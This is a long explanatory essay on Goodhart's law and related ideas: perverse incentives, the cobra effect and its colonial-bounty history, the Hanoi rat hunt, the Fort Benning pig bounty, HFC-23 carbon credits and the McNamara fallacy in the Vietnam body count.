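# The cobra effect, the McNamara fallacy and surrogation: three relatives of Goodhart's law

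## Goodhart's law and perverse incentives: what the terms mean

Goodhart's law is that a statistical measure tends to lose its link to what it tracked once someone uses it as a target. It is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who advised the Bank of England. Writers on management and public policy often mention three other ideas alongside it. The cobra effect occurs when a reward worsens the problem it was meant to reduce. The McNamara fallacy is the error of treating what can't be counted as though it did not exist. Surrogation means coming to treat a measure as the thing it stands for. Understanding any of these requires knowing Goodhart's law and the older idea of a perverse incentive, two concepts that people often confuse.

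### From money supply to exam results

Goodhart's law came out of monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks wanted to hold down inflation but could not set it directly, so they tried to influence it through something they might be able to control, the money supply. Economists count money in several ways (cash alone, cash plus bank deposits, and so on), and each central bank picked the measure that had so far moved most steadily with national income. Britain adopted a new approach to managing money and credit in 1971, and Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, described the experience of running it as "troublesome and at times unhappy".

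By 1975 many of these steady relationships had broken down. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney that July, Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The fullest recollection of the remark is *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account, evidently Goodhart's own, that a central-banking blog reposted without a byline. It describes the remark as a humorous aside based on "just some limited empirical observation". Goodhart also complained mildly to an interviewer for Radix UK's *Big data* that he was better known for "a throwaway line in a speech" than for hundreds of serious articles.

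There was only a little evidence for Goodhart's original claim. The oil shock and inflation of 1973 and 1974 would have upset most economic relationships anyway, but Goodhart was struck that the worst breakdowns seemed to involve whichever measure of money a country had chosen as its target. Chance could explain part of this, since a relationship chosen for its excellent record will usually do less well afterwards. But that would only bring the chosen measure back to the level of the others, and Goodhart remembered it doing worse than they did.

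McIntyre (2000), a Cambridge mathematician who collected early statements of the law, quotes a reference book's explanation that financial institutions can "easily devise new types of financial assets". If the central bank restricts one kind of deposit, banks offer customers another kind that the official count leaves out. The official count then grows more slowly, but spending continues. Officials may change their behavior too. Once they have announced a target, they want to show that they hit it, and *Goodhart's law* notes that they may hold back when they see the people they regulate manipulating the result.

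Most people now know the law in the words of the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She wrote this in a 1997 article on audit in British universities. Her example was the upper second-class degree. The more everyone expects students to get one, the less anybody can learn from it about a particular student. Strathern was building on a version that the accounting scholar Keith Hoskin had published a year earlier, and *Building less-flawed metrics* credits the American social scientist Donald Campbell with having the underlying idea first.

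Strathern's wording is broader and blunter than Goodhart's. Goodhart said that a relationship between two quantities would *tend* to collapse when used for control, while Strathern's sentence covers any measure and drops the "tend". The 1975 evidence supports only Goodhart's more cautious version.

A proxy is a measure that stands in for a goal that is harder to measure, such as an exam grade for learning. Proxies are imperfect even before anyone aims at them. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* attributes this to limits of time and money. For example, journal editors would like to know whether a study will replicate before they accept it, but that information does not exist yet. Gaming is knowingly raising a measure without serving the goal behind it. A proxy can also fail without gaming. A teacher who drills pupils on last year's questions,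 sincerely believing it helps them learn, can still make the exam a worse measure of learning.

A recent case at Amazon is a plain example of gaming. The Financial Times' *Amazon staff use AI tool for unnecessary tasks to inflate usage scores*, which Fortune (2026) dates to May 12, 2026, reported that the company wanted more than 80 percent of its developers to use AI each week. It had also begun ranking staff on internal leaderboards by how many tokens (the units of text and other data that AI models process) they consumed. Some employees responded by setting an in-house tool called MeshClaw to do unnecessary jobs. Amazon had told staff that the figures would not count in performance reviews, but several believed that managers were watching anyway, which was enough incentive to inflate them.

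These accounts come from unnamed employees, and nobody has published a figure for how much of the usage was waste, but later reporting supports the basic story. The technology site 404 Media spoke to employees who admitted cheating, including one who did so after managers complained of too little AI use. Amazon then closed the leaderboard, saying it had succeeded in encouraging adoption, while staff suspected that the real reasons were the cheating and the cost. Around the same time, according to the trade publication HR Brew, a senior vice president asked employees not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI".

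### An incentive can be perverse without a measure

The Amazon leaderboard was also a perverse incentive, which is a reward or penalty that leads people to act against the purpose of whoever set it. Although many examples involve a score, Goodhart's law and perverse incentives are not the same subject, as a US food law shows.

In 2021 Congress added sesame to the list of major allergens that food makers must declare, starting in 2023. A bakery that used sesame in some products now had to keep stray seeds out of all the others, which required costly cleaning and separate production lines. It could not print "contains sesame" on a loaf made without any. Many companies found it cheaper to add a little sesame to recipes that had never included it and list it on the label. As a result, people with the allergy, whom Congress had meant to help, found sesame in foods they used to eat safely.

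The law made it expensive for bakeries to honestly avoid the ingredient and cheap to include it deliberately, so firms included it. Goodhart's law doesn't apply here because no regulator was scoring the bakeries, so there was no proxy to corrupt.

### When a bounty breeds its own pest

The best-known perverse incentive is the bounty, a payment for each pest killed, which people claim by handing in a body or body part. The obvious risk is that someone might breed the animals to collect the payment. Whether anyone will, and whether it matters, depends on figures such as the size of the payment and the cost of raising an animal.

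Breeding a pest to collect a bounty is profitable only if the bounty exceeds the cost of rearing the animal. If a town pays $10 for each dead rat and rearing one costs $6 in food, cages and time, a breeder makes $4 per rat. If the town paid $5, the breeder would lose $1 per rat.

That is still not enough to make anyone breed rats, because hunting pays too. While rats are plentiful, catching one might take $3 worth of time, so a hunter clears $7 and has no reason to breed. But as hunters succeed, rats become scarce and each one takes longer to find. Once a catch costs $8, the hunter clears only $2, while a breeder still makes $4. People prefer breeding only when it costs less than hunting, so a bounty can work as intended for months and then encourage breeding because it has made rats scarce.

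The town can use the same numbers to set a safe reward. The reward must be more than the cost of catching a rat, or nobody will hunt, and less than the cost of rearing one, or somebody will breed them. At the start, any reward between $3 and $6 works. When catching a rat costs $8 and rearing one costs $6, no reward works, because any payment high enough to attract hunters also attracts breeders. Unless inspectors can tell wild rats from farmed ones, money alone will not get rid of the last wild rats.

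Even so, a farmed rat that its breeder kills and hands in costs the town $10 but doesn't change the number of rats on the streets. Similarly, at some American gun buybacks, residents 3D-printed crude parts that just met the legal definition of a firearm and turned them in for cash. The organizers lost money on objects that nobody would otherwise have made, but the parts did not end up on the street.

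The problem ends worse than it began only if breeders release more animals than hunters killed, assuming that every released animal survives and the wild population would otherwise have stayed level. Say the town started with 10,000 wild rats and hunters killed 6,000, leaving 4,000. The town then discovers the farms and cancels the bounty, and breeders release their rats, which are now worthless. If they release 5,000, the total is 9,000, fewer than at the start. If they release 7,000, it is 11,000. If only half of the released rats survive, breeders must release more than 12,000 for the total to exceed the original 10,000.

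In *Bounties, Grants, and Market-Making Entrepreneurship*, Lucas and Fuller (2018) retell the cobra story, which they call an anecdote, and their version includes this whole sequence, from hunting to breeding to release.

### Making a gas in order to destroy it

In one documented case, firms did manufacture the problem for the reward. HFC-23 is a waste gas from making HCFC-22, a common refrigerant. Under the accounting rules of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, one tonne of HFC-23 counted as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The treaty's Clean Development Mechanism gave factories in developing countries one credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide, or its equivalent, that they kept out of the air, so burning one tonne of HFC-23 earned 11,700 credits. The factories could sell these credits to buyers in richer countries, who could then emit an extra tonne for each credit.

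In a 2007 *Nature* commentary, *Is the global carbon market working?*, the legal scholar Michael Wara compared the value of these credits with the cost of earning them. At about €10 each, the HFC-23 credits due by 2012 would be worth some €4.7 billion, while capturing and destroying the gas would cost less than €100 million, or roughly 20 cents per credit. A plant whose waste gas came to 3 percent of its refrigerant output would earn 351 credits, worth €3,510, for each tonne of refrigerant it made. Wara estimated that producers could earn almost twice as much from the credits as from selling the refrigerant.

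The scheme's administrators saw the danger early, so they limited credits to plants with a production history and capped the rate of waste gas that a plant could claim for. Factories in Russia, which earned credits under a sister program, provided clear evidence that such limits mattered. Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss reported in *Nature Climate Change* in 2015 that every Russian project destroying HFC-23 or SF6, another potent industrial gas, raised its output of waste gas to unprecedented levels once it could earn credits by producing more.

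Although nobody released this gas, it did harm through the credits, which let their buyers emit more. When a factory destroys gas that it would otherwise have vented, the cut is real and offsets the buyer's extra emissions. But when a factory makes gas only to burn it, there is no cut to offset them, so total emissions rise, just as the number of wild cobras rose when breeders released their snakes.

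The European Union, the main market for HFC-23 credits, barred them from its emissions trading system from May 2013. Wara had suggested the simpler approach of paying the factories directly for the cost of destroying the gas. A bounty set the same way would be close to the cost of the job, leaving no profit in breeding more animals.

### "It will backfire" as an argument

The economist Albert Hirschman was suspicious of the belief that well-meant policies generally backfire, which memorable cases like HFC-23 encourage. *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric* (Hirschman, 1988), a lecture given at the University of Michigan, collects two centuries of claims that a reform would produce the exact opposite of its aim. Edmund Burke predicted in 1790 that the French Revolution's pursuit of liberty would end in oligarchy. An English essayist of 1833 called the Poor Laws, which gave relief to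 the destitute, "the arch-creator of distress". In 1984 Charles Murray wrote of American welfare: "We tried to provide more for the poor and produced more poor instead." Hirschman attributes the argument's popularity partly to tactics. Critics who cannot attack a popular goal directly can endorse it and say that the reform defeats it.

Acting on the claim has also done harm. Britain's Poor Law of 1834 confined relief to deliberately harsh workhouses so that nobody would find poverty attractive, and their cruelty discredited the claim for decades.

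Hirschman accepted that perverse effects exist but held that they are much rarer than people claim, for several reasons. Some side effects are welcome and go unnoticed. Some benefits give people little incentive to acquire the condition that qualifies them; people are unlikely to blind themselves, for example, to collect a disability payment. More often a side effect cancels only part of the gain. Seat belts may make some drivers careless, but Hirschman thought it quite unlikely that total deaths would rise. Governments that adjust policy step by step also have a chance to notice when a policy backfires and correct it.

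This is persuasive up to a point, but it is mostly an argument from plausibility. Hirschman doesn't count how many policies backfired and how many didn't. His best evidence is one case he had researched himself, a Colombian land law of 1936. According to most local accounts, the law led landowners to evict the tenants it was meant to help. Hirschman went through the record and concluded that commentators had repeated this story reflexively and that the law had done considerable good.

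The sociologist Robert Merton treated the wider subject more neutrally in his 1936 paper *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*. He asked why actions have results that nobody foresaw, and identified five causes: ignorance, error, an interest so pressing that people ignore what else will follow, values that rule out weighing consequences, and predictions that change behavior once they are public. None of these implies that the result must be bad, let alone the reverse of the aim. Hirschman similarly complained that people who always expect a backfire remove the uncertainty that the idea of unintended consequences had brought into social thought.

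Merton also named two difficulties in showing that an action backfired. The first is establishing that the action caused the result, which might have happened anyway. The second is establishing what people intended, because they revise their account of their intentions once they see the outcome. Merton's example is a rider who is thrown from a horse and says he was "simply dismounting".

A problem can get worse under a policy that hasn't backfired. Suppose a policy aims to cut a town's burglaries from 1,000 a year to 700, and a year later there are 1,050. If there would have been 1,200 without the policy, it prevented 150 burglaries but missed its target. A policy backfires only if the thing it was supposed to improve ends up worse than it would have been otherwise, so a critic needs a good estimate of what would have happened without the policy. It also helps a great deal to have evidence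 that people were responding to the reward, such as bad behavior that starts when the reward starts and fades when it stops.

The Russian factories come close to that standard, because their waste gas rose when producing extra waste became profitable. The sesame law is harder to judge. If it was meant to give people with the allergy more food they could safely eat, the new recipes worked against that purpose. But if it was meant to keep them from eating sesame unknowingly, honest labels may have worked well, and only a rise in allergic reactions above the number expected without the law would show that it backfired.

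## The cobra effect: Siebert's term and the record of colonial bounties

The cobra effect takes its name from a story about Delhi under British rule. A colonial governor wants to reduce the number of cobras in the city, so he offers a bounty for each dead one. People kill snakes for the money, and then some start farming cobras. Officials notice that they are paying for suspiciously many snakes and cancel the scheme. The farmers release their now worthless cobras, and Delhi ends up with more than it started with.

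Vikas Mehrotra, a finance professor, told the story roughly this way in a 2012 episode of the radio show Freakonomics, adding that the release made things worse "by a few orders of magnitude". He gave no year or reward size and did not name the official in charge ("the British governor, or whoever"). Other details vary between versions. Mehrotra's cobra farmers hand in skins, while Lucas and Fuller have them hand in tails. *The Cobra Effect and the Colonial Gaze* (Le Breton, 2024) mentions only dead cobras.

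### Where the story came from

Horst Siebert, a German economist, named the effect in 2001 in *Der Kobra-Effekt*, a book about avoiding mistakes in economic policy. Historic UK's *The Cobra Effect* credits Siebert with first using the story as an analogy for other situations. But Siebert didn't invent the story, which Christian Schwarz had apparently told by 1996 in a guide for churches that wanted to grow.

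The idea that bounties breed snakes is much older. Mark Twain, who died in 1910, recalled in his autobiography that his wife once offered a bounty on flies in their house, and their children saw a chance to get rich. Twain wrote that any government could have warned her that the way to get more wolves in America, rabbits in Australia or snakes in India was to pay for their scalps: "Then every patriot goes to raising them." His joke suggests that readers of the time would recognize the suspicion that people in India bred snakes for bounties, though he doesn't mention Delhi, a governor or a mass release.

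It is unclear where Siebert found the Delhi version. Friends of Snakes Society, an Indian snake rescue and conservation group, has done most of the archive work on the story and accuses Siebert of repeating an anecdote without checking the records. But its report, *How a 19th-Century Colonial Rumour Became an Economics Lesson*, does not quote his book or discuss whether he gave a source.

### Snake bounties in British India

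The group posted its report in 2025 and expanded it in September 2026. The newspapers and government papers it cites prove that British officials paid for dead snakes. Joseph Fayrer, a senior medical adviser to the British government on India, estimated in 1878 that snakes killed more than 20,000 people a year there. Doctors at the time had no effective treatment for a cobra bite.

In 1872 the Madras Presidency, a large province in southern India, began paying two annas, or threepence, for each venomous snake, which was about a day's wage in Bengal two years later. People claimed for 74 snakes in March 1872 and for 425,057 in a single month a year later. The year's total passed 1.25 million snakes and cost £15,728. Breeding could explain such a rise, but so could news of the reward spreading across the province. On May 28, 1873, the government halved the payment to one anna and limited it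 to cobras.

The *Morning Advertiser*, a London newspaper, covered the cut that September. Its writer attributed the decision to cost, then added that "it was alleged that some of the natives used to breed cobras" for the money. In the same sentence, the writer questioned the allegation, because Madras had so much wild scrub that the supply of snakes to catch seemed unlimited.

The Friends of Snakes Society concludes that the government was worried about money, not fraud. The way the government cut the bounty partly supports this. Officials who believed that people were farming cobras would hardly have kept paying for cobras while dropping every other snake, although halving the reward would have made farming less attractive. In any case, Madras did not cancel its bounty, whereas the breeders in the Delhi story release their snakes because the bounty is cancelled. Madras was still paying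 one anna in 1878, according to a list of rewards that Fayrer published that year.

A Yorkshire newspaper, the *Driffield Times*, went further in 1876, passing on an insinuation that "the wily Hindoo" had taken up snake breeding and had reared in his backyard nine-tenths of the cobras killed in Bengal. People had killed 82,391 cobras there in 1875, so the claim implied more than 74,000 farmed snakes. The newspaper offered no evidence. The Friends of Snakes Society calls the claim absurd, partly because a bounty trial in Bengal in 1874 had brought in so few cobras. But the group acknowledges that the trial took place outside the snake season, so the comparison proves little.

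In April 1877 the Government of Bombay considered whether higher rewards would reduce deaths from snakebite, and concluded that they would "put a premium on breeding" snakes. This was a prediction about higher rewards, and the officials cited no case of anyone breeding snakes for the existing reward.

Ten years later the same government asked the Bombay Natural History Society about a rumor that people in two districts, Satara and Ratnagiri, were breeding snakes for the reward. The society printed its answer in its journal as *Snake-Breeding for the Government Reward*. H. M. Phipson, its honorary secretary, called breeding in confinement "highly improbable". Phipson knew of no case of cobras breeding in captivity, and thought the two common local vipers, which bear live young, would probably need a very carefully built snake house.

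Phipson, however, described something close to breeding. People in the jungle often picked up snake eggs and kept them until they hatched, to claim the reward if the young were venomous. Phipson also thought it "quite possible" that some had briefly kept pregnant saw-scaled vipers to claim for the newborns. Phipson saw little or no harm in keeping the vipers and wanted the government to encourage the egg collecting, presumably because those eggs would otherwise have hatched in the wild. The note ends with the remark that district officers often mentioned such rumors, and "the sooner the truth is ascertained the better."

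The Friends of Snakes Society presents this as an expert investigation with an "unequivocal" answer. It reports the eggs and the vipers but leaves out the closing appeal for the truth. Phipson gave an opinion by letter and mentioned no visit to either district.

The practice of claiming for newborn snakes also weakens an argument Fayrer made in November 1891. He wrote that "it would never pay to breed poisonous snakes", considering how long they take to grow, and the Government of India circulated his note to the provinces. But if people could claim for a snake on the day it hatched, they needed only some eggs or a pregnant female and didn't have to raise the snakes to full size.

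The group thinks Fayrer's opinion carries extra weight because he favored killing snakes for rewards. But his support for rewards seems like a reason to give his opinion less weight. Opponents of rewards were using the breeding rumor as an argument, so he had a strong motive to dismiss it.

The rumor survived anyway. In April 1907, Mr. Rees, a member of the British Parliament, asked a question that assumed the bounties encouraged "professional snake charmers to breed poisonous snakes" (Hansard, 1907). Without commenting on the breeding, John Morley, the minister responsible for India, replied that local governments could offer rewards if they wished and that together they usually spent no more than £200 a year. Madras alone had spent nearly 80 times that amount in the first year of its bounty.

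None of these records concerns Delhi. The closest is an entry in Fayrer's 1878 list for Punjab, the province that then included Delhi, which paid two annas per snake. The city may therefore have had a bounty, but the group found no contemporary record of a cobra-breeding operation anywhere in India, and no prosecution for one. In *Cobra skin and rat tails* (The Week, 2019), the economist Bibek Debroy, then chair of the Indian prime minister's Economic Advisory Council, called the episode "a wonderful story" but wrote that he had also seen nothing to suggest it ever occurred.

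Friends of Snakes Society goes further and says the story "almost certainly never happened". Its documents show officials and journalists discussing snake breeding for more than thirty years without identifying a breeder, which is a good reason to treat the Delhi story as a legend. They can't rule out that someone in India bred snakes for the money.

### Whether to keep the name

Friends of Snakes Society wants people to stop using the term. It argues that each retelling spreads colonial misinformation that "caricatured Indians as cunning opportunists", and that "perverse incentive" or "policy backfire" could replace it. The sentence in the *Driffield Times* shows that some of the people spreading the rumor were prejudiced. Less convincingly, the group says that nobody made similar accusations about tigers or wolves, and takes this as a sign that the rumor came from colonial imagination.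 Tigers are much harder to keep than snake eggs, and Twain made the same joke about Americans and wolves.

The best reason to keep the term "cobra effect" is that it is more precise than the alternatives, since not every perverse incentive enlarges the original problem. A name can be useful even when the story behind it is false, as long as writers say so, although correcting the story still repeats its caricature.

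### Hanoi's rats

Michael Vann, a historian at Sacramento State University, told Freakonomics he is "pushing for the rat effect" as an alternative name, referring to a 1902 bounty in Hanoi for which there are real records.

In 1995, Vann came across a file on the destruction of animals in the French colonial archives in Aix-en-Provence. It contained about a hundred identical forms listing the rats killed in two districts of Hanoi between April and July 1902, without explanation. Vann worked out the rest over many years from other archives, memoirs and medical records. He described the discovery to Franceschini in a 2020 interview, *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt*, which shares its title with Vann's book.

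The French were rebuilding Hanoi as a model colonial city, with wide avenues and about 19 kilometers of sewers. Brown rats, which seem to have arrived on ships and trains from China, thrived in the sewers and climbed the pipes into the toilets of French homes. Plague was spreading from southern China at the same time, and scientists had recently discovered that rat fleas carried it. City officials paid Vietnamese catchers to go into the sewers and kill the rats.

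The daily totals rose from a few hundred to 7,442 on May 19. Murder Is Everywhere (2017), a blog that draws on an earlier paper by Vann, gives 15,041 for May 30. Vann put the peak at 20,114 rats on June 12, while the blog gives 20,112 on June 21, so someone probably made a copying error. The totals then fell to thousands, hundreds and dozens, and the last form records no rats.

The city also offered the public one cent per rat. *Interview with Michael G. Vann* (Gilbert, 2018) explains that officials did not want thousands of dead rats at city hall, so they asked for only the tails. After about three months, they discovered live rats without tails just outside Hanoi. They then found villagers raising rats for their tails, and a black market that drew on rats from all over Tonkin, the region around the city.

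Asking for tails made cheating easy. A dead rat earned its catcher one cent, but a rat that survived losing its tail could breed, and each of its young had a tail worth another cent. Debroy's figures in The Week, five litters a year of seven to fourteen young, imply 35 to 70 new tails a year from one pair. Tails stopped being a reliable proxy for dead rats when people began taking them from live ones.

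Vann's interviews differ on when the public bounty began. In the Freakonomics interview, hired catchers produced the huge totals first, and officials turned to the public because the catchers were not noticeably reducing the rat population. In the account he gave Franceschini, the sewer workers went on strike at the outset, and the hundreds of thousands of rats were counted under the bounty. The 20,000 rats reported on the peak day were all dead if catchers delivered whole bodies, but some may still have been alive if the forms record tails.

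This evidence is much stronger than anything from India, but it comes mainly from French officials. They said they had discovered the tailless rats, the farms and the smuggling, and blaming residents gave them an excuse for a failed campaign. But the story also made them look foolish, so they had little reason to invent it. In his interviews, Vann doesn't say how many farms there were or what share of the tails came from them.

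No account of the episode includes a count of the rats living in Hanoi. Debroy writes in The Week that the city had more rats when it scrapped the scheme than when it started, but gives no figure. The falling kill totals don't settle the question, since they could reflect fewer rats, less hunting or the end of the program. The bounty was clearly a perverse incentive and may also have been a cobra effect, but nobody has shown that it left Hanoi with more rats than it would otherwise have had.

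### Fort Benning's pigs

Researchers did estimate the number of animals during a more recent bounty at Fort Benning, a US Army base of 737 square kilometers, mostly in Georgia. Wild pigs there were damaging rare plants, preying on protected animals and disrupting military training. In June 2007 the base began paying hunters $25 for each pig's tail, with the stated goal of getting rid of every pig. It raised the payment to $40 in January 2008 after hunters complained about fuel costs.

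A team from Auburn University was already monitoring the pigs for another project. In *Effectiveness of a Bounty Program for Reducing Wild Pig Densities*, Ditchkoff, Holtfreter and Williams (2017) used its cameras to track pigs in two areas of about 36 square kilometers each between July 2007 and February 2008. The cameras took a picture every three minutes for five to seven days at a time, at up to 27 sites per area. The researchers then used a statistical model to estimate pig density from repeated counts.

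| | South area (hunters could use bait) | North area (no bait) |
|---|---|---|
| Pigs killed during the study | 78 | 12 |
| Pigs per square kilometer, first survey | 1.52 | 1.58 |
| Pigs per square kilometer, last survey | 3.52 | 1.95 |
| Young per adult female, first survey | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Young per adult female, last survey | 3.38 | 2.91 |

Hunters reported killing 1,138 pigs across the base, and the program cost $57,296, including traps and bait. Even so, pig density more than doubled in the south. The increase in the north was within the margin of error.

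One reason is that the hunters killed too few pigs. Before the bounty, hunters had killed an average of 939 a year without reducing the population. Ditchkoff and colleagues considered the number killed under the bounty comparable to that average, although it covered only about nine months.

They also suggested two ways the program may have helped the pigs. First, the base supplied free bait, and hunters spread 40 tons of corn and 30 tons of cafeteria waste around the woods. Well-fed sows produce more young. Second, adult males, which some hunters prize as trophies, made up 45 percent of the pigs killed in the south. Killing males does little to slow the population's growth because one male can mate with many females. If this explanation is right, the base ended up with more pigs even though nobody bred them for the reward.

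The researchers couldn't test that explanation, because natural food was also becoming more plentiful. A severe drought was easing, and the autumn of 2007 brought an unusually large acorn crop. The number of young per female nearly tripled even in the north, where hunters could not use bait. The acorns alone might also have helped the southern pigs more, because the southern area was mostly lowland hardwood forest, where oaks were common, while the northern one was mostly pine. The bounty covered the whole base, so the researchers had no similar area without a bounty from which to estimate how many pigs there would have been anyway.

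Some hunters may have cheated as well. A meat processor near the base told Freakonomics that people had asked him for tails, and a taxidermist said that hunters had wanted to buy them from a friend's pig farm. A piglet cost $5 or $10, far less than the reward for its tail. Holtfreter, one of the Auburn researchers, did not believe some of the hunters' reports, such as 30 pigs killed on a sandy hill where tanks trained. A biologist at the base had no record of fraud, and few of the people interviewed thought it was widespread. Tails from farm pigs would inflate the hunters' total without adding pigs to the woods. The bounty ended after three years and about $125,000 in payments.

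## The McNamara fallacy: Yankelovich's four steps and the Vietnam body count

At Fort Benning, researchers could compare the number of tails with an estimate of the pigs still alive. Often such an estimate is hard to get, so nobody has one and people rely on the count alone. The McNamara fallacy is making decisions based on what is easy to measure and eventually treating what isn't measured as unimportant or unreal. It is named after Robert McNamara, president of the Ford Motor Company before he served as US Secretary of Defense from 1961 to 1968, during the American build-up in Vietnam.

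### The four steps

Daniel Yankelovich, an American pollster and market researcher, described the fallacy in four steps in 1971. Today in Science History's *Daniel Yankelovich Quotes* reproduces the wording. First, people measure whatever is easy to measure, which he thought was fine "as far as it goes". Second, they disregard what they can't easily measure or give it an arbitrary number, which he called "artificial and misleading". Third, they presume that it isn't very important, which he called "blindness". Fourth, they say that it doesn't exist, which he called "suicide".

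The error begins at the second step, but it is still fairly easy to correct there, because someone who knowingly leaves a factor out can allow for it when making the decision. By the third step, people assume the factor doesn't matter, so they make no allowance for it. Giving the factor an arbitrary number, a common remedy, is also part of the second-step error. A manager who enters staff morale in a spreadsheet as 6 out of 10, with no basis for the 6, has learned nothing about morale.

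Yankelovich's own example was research on small cars that he gave Ford during McNamara's time there, according to Jono's post *The McNamara Fallacy* on the illustrated newsletter Sketchplanations. Some of the research was statistical, such as who bought small cars, and some concerned what the cars meant to people. When Ford assessed the research, it discarded the findings about meaning and kept the demographic figures, although the figures were less important.

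### A marketing talk that became a story about war

Yankelovich introduced the term in "The New Odds", a talk at a marketing conference of the Sales Executives Club of New York on October 15, 1971. The trade magazine *Sales Management* printed it on November 15 as "Interpreting the New Life Styles". Two other records fit this account. In *The Meaning of Marketing*, Zornow (1971), then president of Kodak, addressed the same club on the same day. *Role Conflict* (Nason and Armstrong, 1972) cites a poll on trust in business from a Yankelovich speech to the club, which the Wall Street Journal reported in November 1971, but doesn't give the speech's title. Many later writers credit the four steps to "Corporate Priorities" (1972), which is too late to be the origin.

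Writers also disagree about what Yankelovich had in mind. *Operational data for the risk management of victim operated explosive devices*, a paper on mine clearance, says that the term was coined more for military measures such as the body count, the reported number of enemy dead. The 1971 text suggests he was thinking mainly of Ford. He was speaking to sales executives, used the small-car research as his example, and warned that the fallacy threatened "many aspects of American life, including marketing". He also mentioned that government as well as business had celebrated McNamara's methods, and few listeners in 1971 could have heard McNamara's name without thinking of Vietnam. But he meant no insult, and called McNamara "one of our most distinguished citizens".

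In *‘McNamara's’ and Other Fallacies in Dentistry*, Kelleher (2021) credits the management writer Charles Handy with popularizing the phrase in *The Empty Raincoat*. Kelleher dates that book to 1984, but it came out in 1994.

The historian David Hackett Fischer described nearly the same mistake a year before Yankelovich. His *Historians' Fallacies* (1970) defined the "quantitative fallacy" as the idea that "the facts which count best count most". One study he criticized measured the growth of an American identity by counting British and American words in seven colonial newspapers, but paid too little attention to whether the references were friendly. The study itself had acknowledged that the same method would suggest that Adolf Hitler felt a sense of community with Jews, since he mentioned them so often.

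Fischer thought historians should count everything they could, but he objected to letting the method decide what mattered. Yankelovich's version also explains how sensible people come to do this through a series of small steps.

### Why the Army counted bodies

In most earlier wars, a commander could follow progress on a map, but Vietnam had no front line. The United States was trying to keep the South Vietnamese government in power, and that government already officially held all the contested territory. American troops would clear a district and leave, and the guerrillas would return.

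General William Westmoreland, the American commander from 1964 to 1968, therefore fought a war of attrition. Units went on "search and destroy" missions to find and kill enemy troops, and the plan was to kill them faster than the enemy could replace them. At a conference in Honolulu in February 1966, American leaders set the end of that year as the deadline for reaching this "crossover point".

Counting enemy dead was reasonable under this plan, but to know whether attrition was working, the Army also needed a good estimate of enemy replacements. If the enemy lost 6,000 soldiers in a month and gained 7,000 through recruitment in the South and infiltration from the North, a report of 6,000 dead would sound like success even though the enemy had grown by 1,000. Replacements were much harder to estimate than deaths because the enemy was hiding them.

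### How the count went wrong

Officers had strong reasons to report high numbers, since their superiors judged them by the count. Philip Caputo, a Marine officer who became a journalist, recalled in *A Rumor of War* that commanders passed the pressure to produce bodies on to their men, whose rule was "If it's dead and Vietnamese, it's VC". VC meant the Viet Cong, the southern guerrillas. In a 1970 Army study, junior officers described quotas and orders to recount until they had enough bodies. Some officers simply gamed the count. One company commander said that after a battle in which 78 Americans died, his men found 10 enemy bodies, and that Westmoreland had the figure changed to 475.

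Other errors did not require anyone to lie. American forces assumed that everyone in "free-fire zones" was hostile, so they recorded anyone they killed there as an enemy soldier. After American soldiers murdered several hundred villagers in the My Lai massacre of March 1968, the Army first announced 128 enemy dead and three captured weapons.

During Operation Speedy Express, in the Mekong Delta from December 1968 to May 1969, the 9th Infantry Division reported killing more than 10,000 enemy troops but captured only 748 weapons, about one for every 14 bodies. Soldiers usually carry guns, so the small number of weapons should have raised doubts about the count. The division explained that it had killed many of them at night or from the air, and that many guerrillas did not carry their own weapons, which could explain part of the gap. But an Army inspector general later estimated that the operation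 had caused 5,000 to 7,000 civilian casualties, so a large share of the reported enemy dead were probably civilians.

Many generals also distrusted the body count. In the 1970s Douglas Kinnard, a retired general turned political scientist, surveyed 173 generals who had served in Vietnam. Of those who replied, 61 percent said that the count was "often inflated". The Los Angeles Times later reported that 61 percent had called it "grossly exaggerated", a stronger phrase that seems to come from a comment one general added about "many units". Kinnard did his survey after American troops had left Vietnam, when blaming the numbers was easier, but the junior officers had said much the same in 1970, while Americans were still fighting there.

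The error in the overall total is harder to estimate. The official figure for 1965 to 1974 was 950,765 enemy dead. Defense officials thought this was about 30 percent too high, which would put the true number at roughly 666,000. The historian Guenter Lewy suggested that a third of those may have been civilians, leaving about 444,000 soldiers. Vietnam's defense ministry has reported 849,018 military dead between 1955 and 1975, about a third of them outside combat, which implies some 566,000 combat deaths. More than 300,000 soldiers are also missing. If the reported dead do not include them, adding them brings the combat total to nearly 870,000, and the American figure looks much less inflated, though it would still include civilians.

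Most of these failures are examples of Goodhart's law. Once the body count became a target, it tracked enemy losses much less closely. The McNamara fallacy is a separate error, because even a perfectly accurate count would not have measured recruitment or whether villagers supported the government. Killing civilians could raise the count while driving their relatives to the other side.

### The x-factor

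The best-known evidence for that second charge is an anecdote about Edward Lansdale, an Air Force general and counterinsurgency specialist. In early 1962 McNamara was drawing up a list of measures for tracking the war. Lansdale reportedly said the list lacked an "x-factor". McNamara wrote this down in pencil and asked what it was. When Lansdale said it was the feelings of ordinary rural Vietnamese, McNamara erased it and said sarcastically that Lansdale couldn't measure it.

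The story fits Yankelovich's second step almost too neatly. The usual source is Rufus Phillips's *Why Vietnam Matters*, published in 2008, 46 years after the conversation. Phillips had worked for Lansdale in Vietnam and admired him, and the story makes Lansdale look wise. The exchange may well have happened, but the details deserve some caution.

McNamara's public statements at the time do fit the story. He told a reporter in 1962 that "every quantitative measurement we have shows that we're winning this war". The journalist David Halberstam wrote that Desmond FitzGerald, a senior CIA officer who briefed McNamara weekly, told him in 1964 that most of the statistics were meaningless and that the war would be much harder than expected. In Halberstam's account, McNamara nodded and never asked FitzGerald for another briefing.

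### What McNamara's own numbers showed

The Army collected many figures besides the body count. Gregory Daddis, an Army officer and historian, went through its records for *No Sure Victory* (2011) and found that headquarters tracked roads opened, weapons captured, villages secured and much else, but never worked out which measures showed progress toward winning. When an army has dozens of indicators and doesn't know how to weigh them, it can usually find some that are going up.

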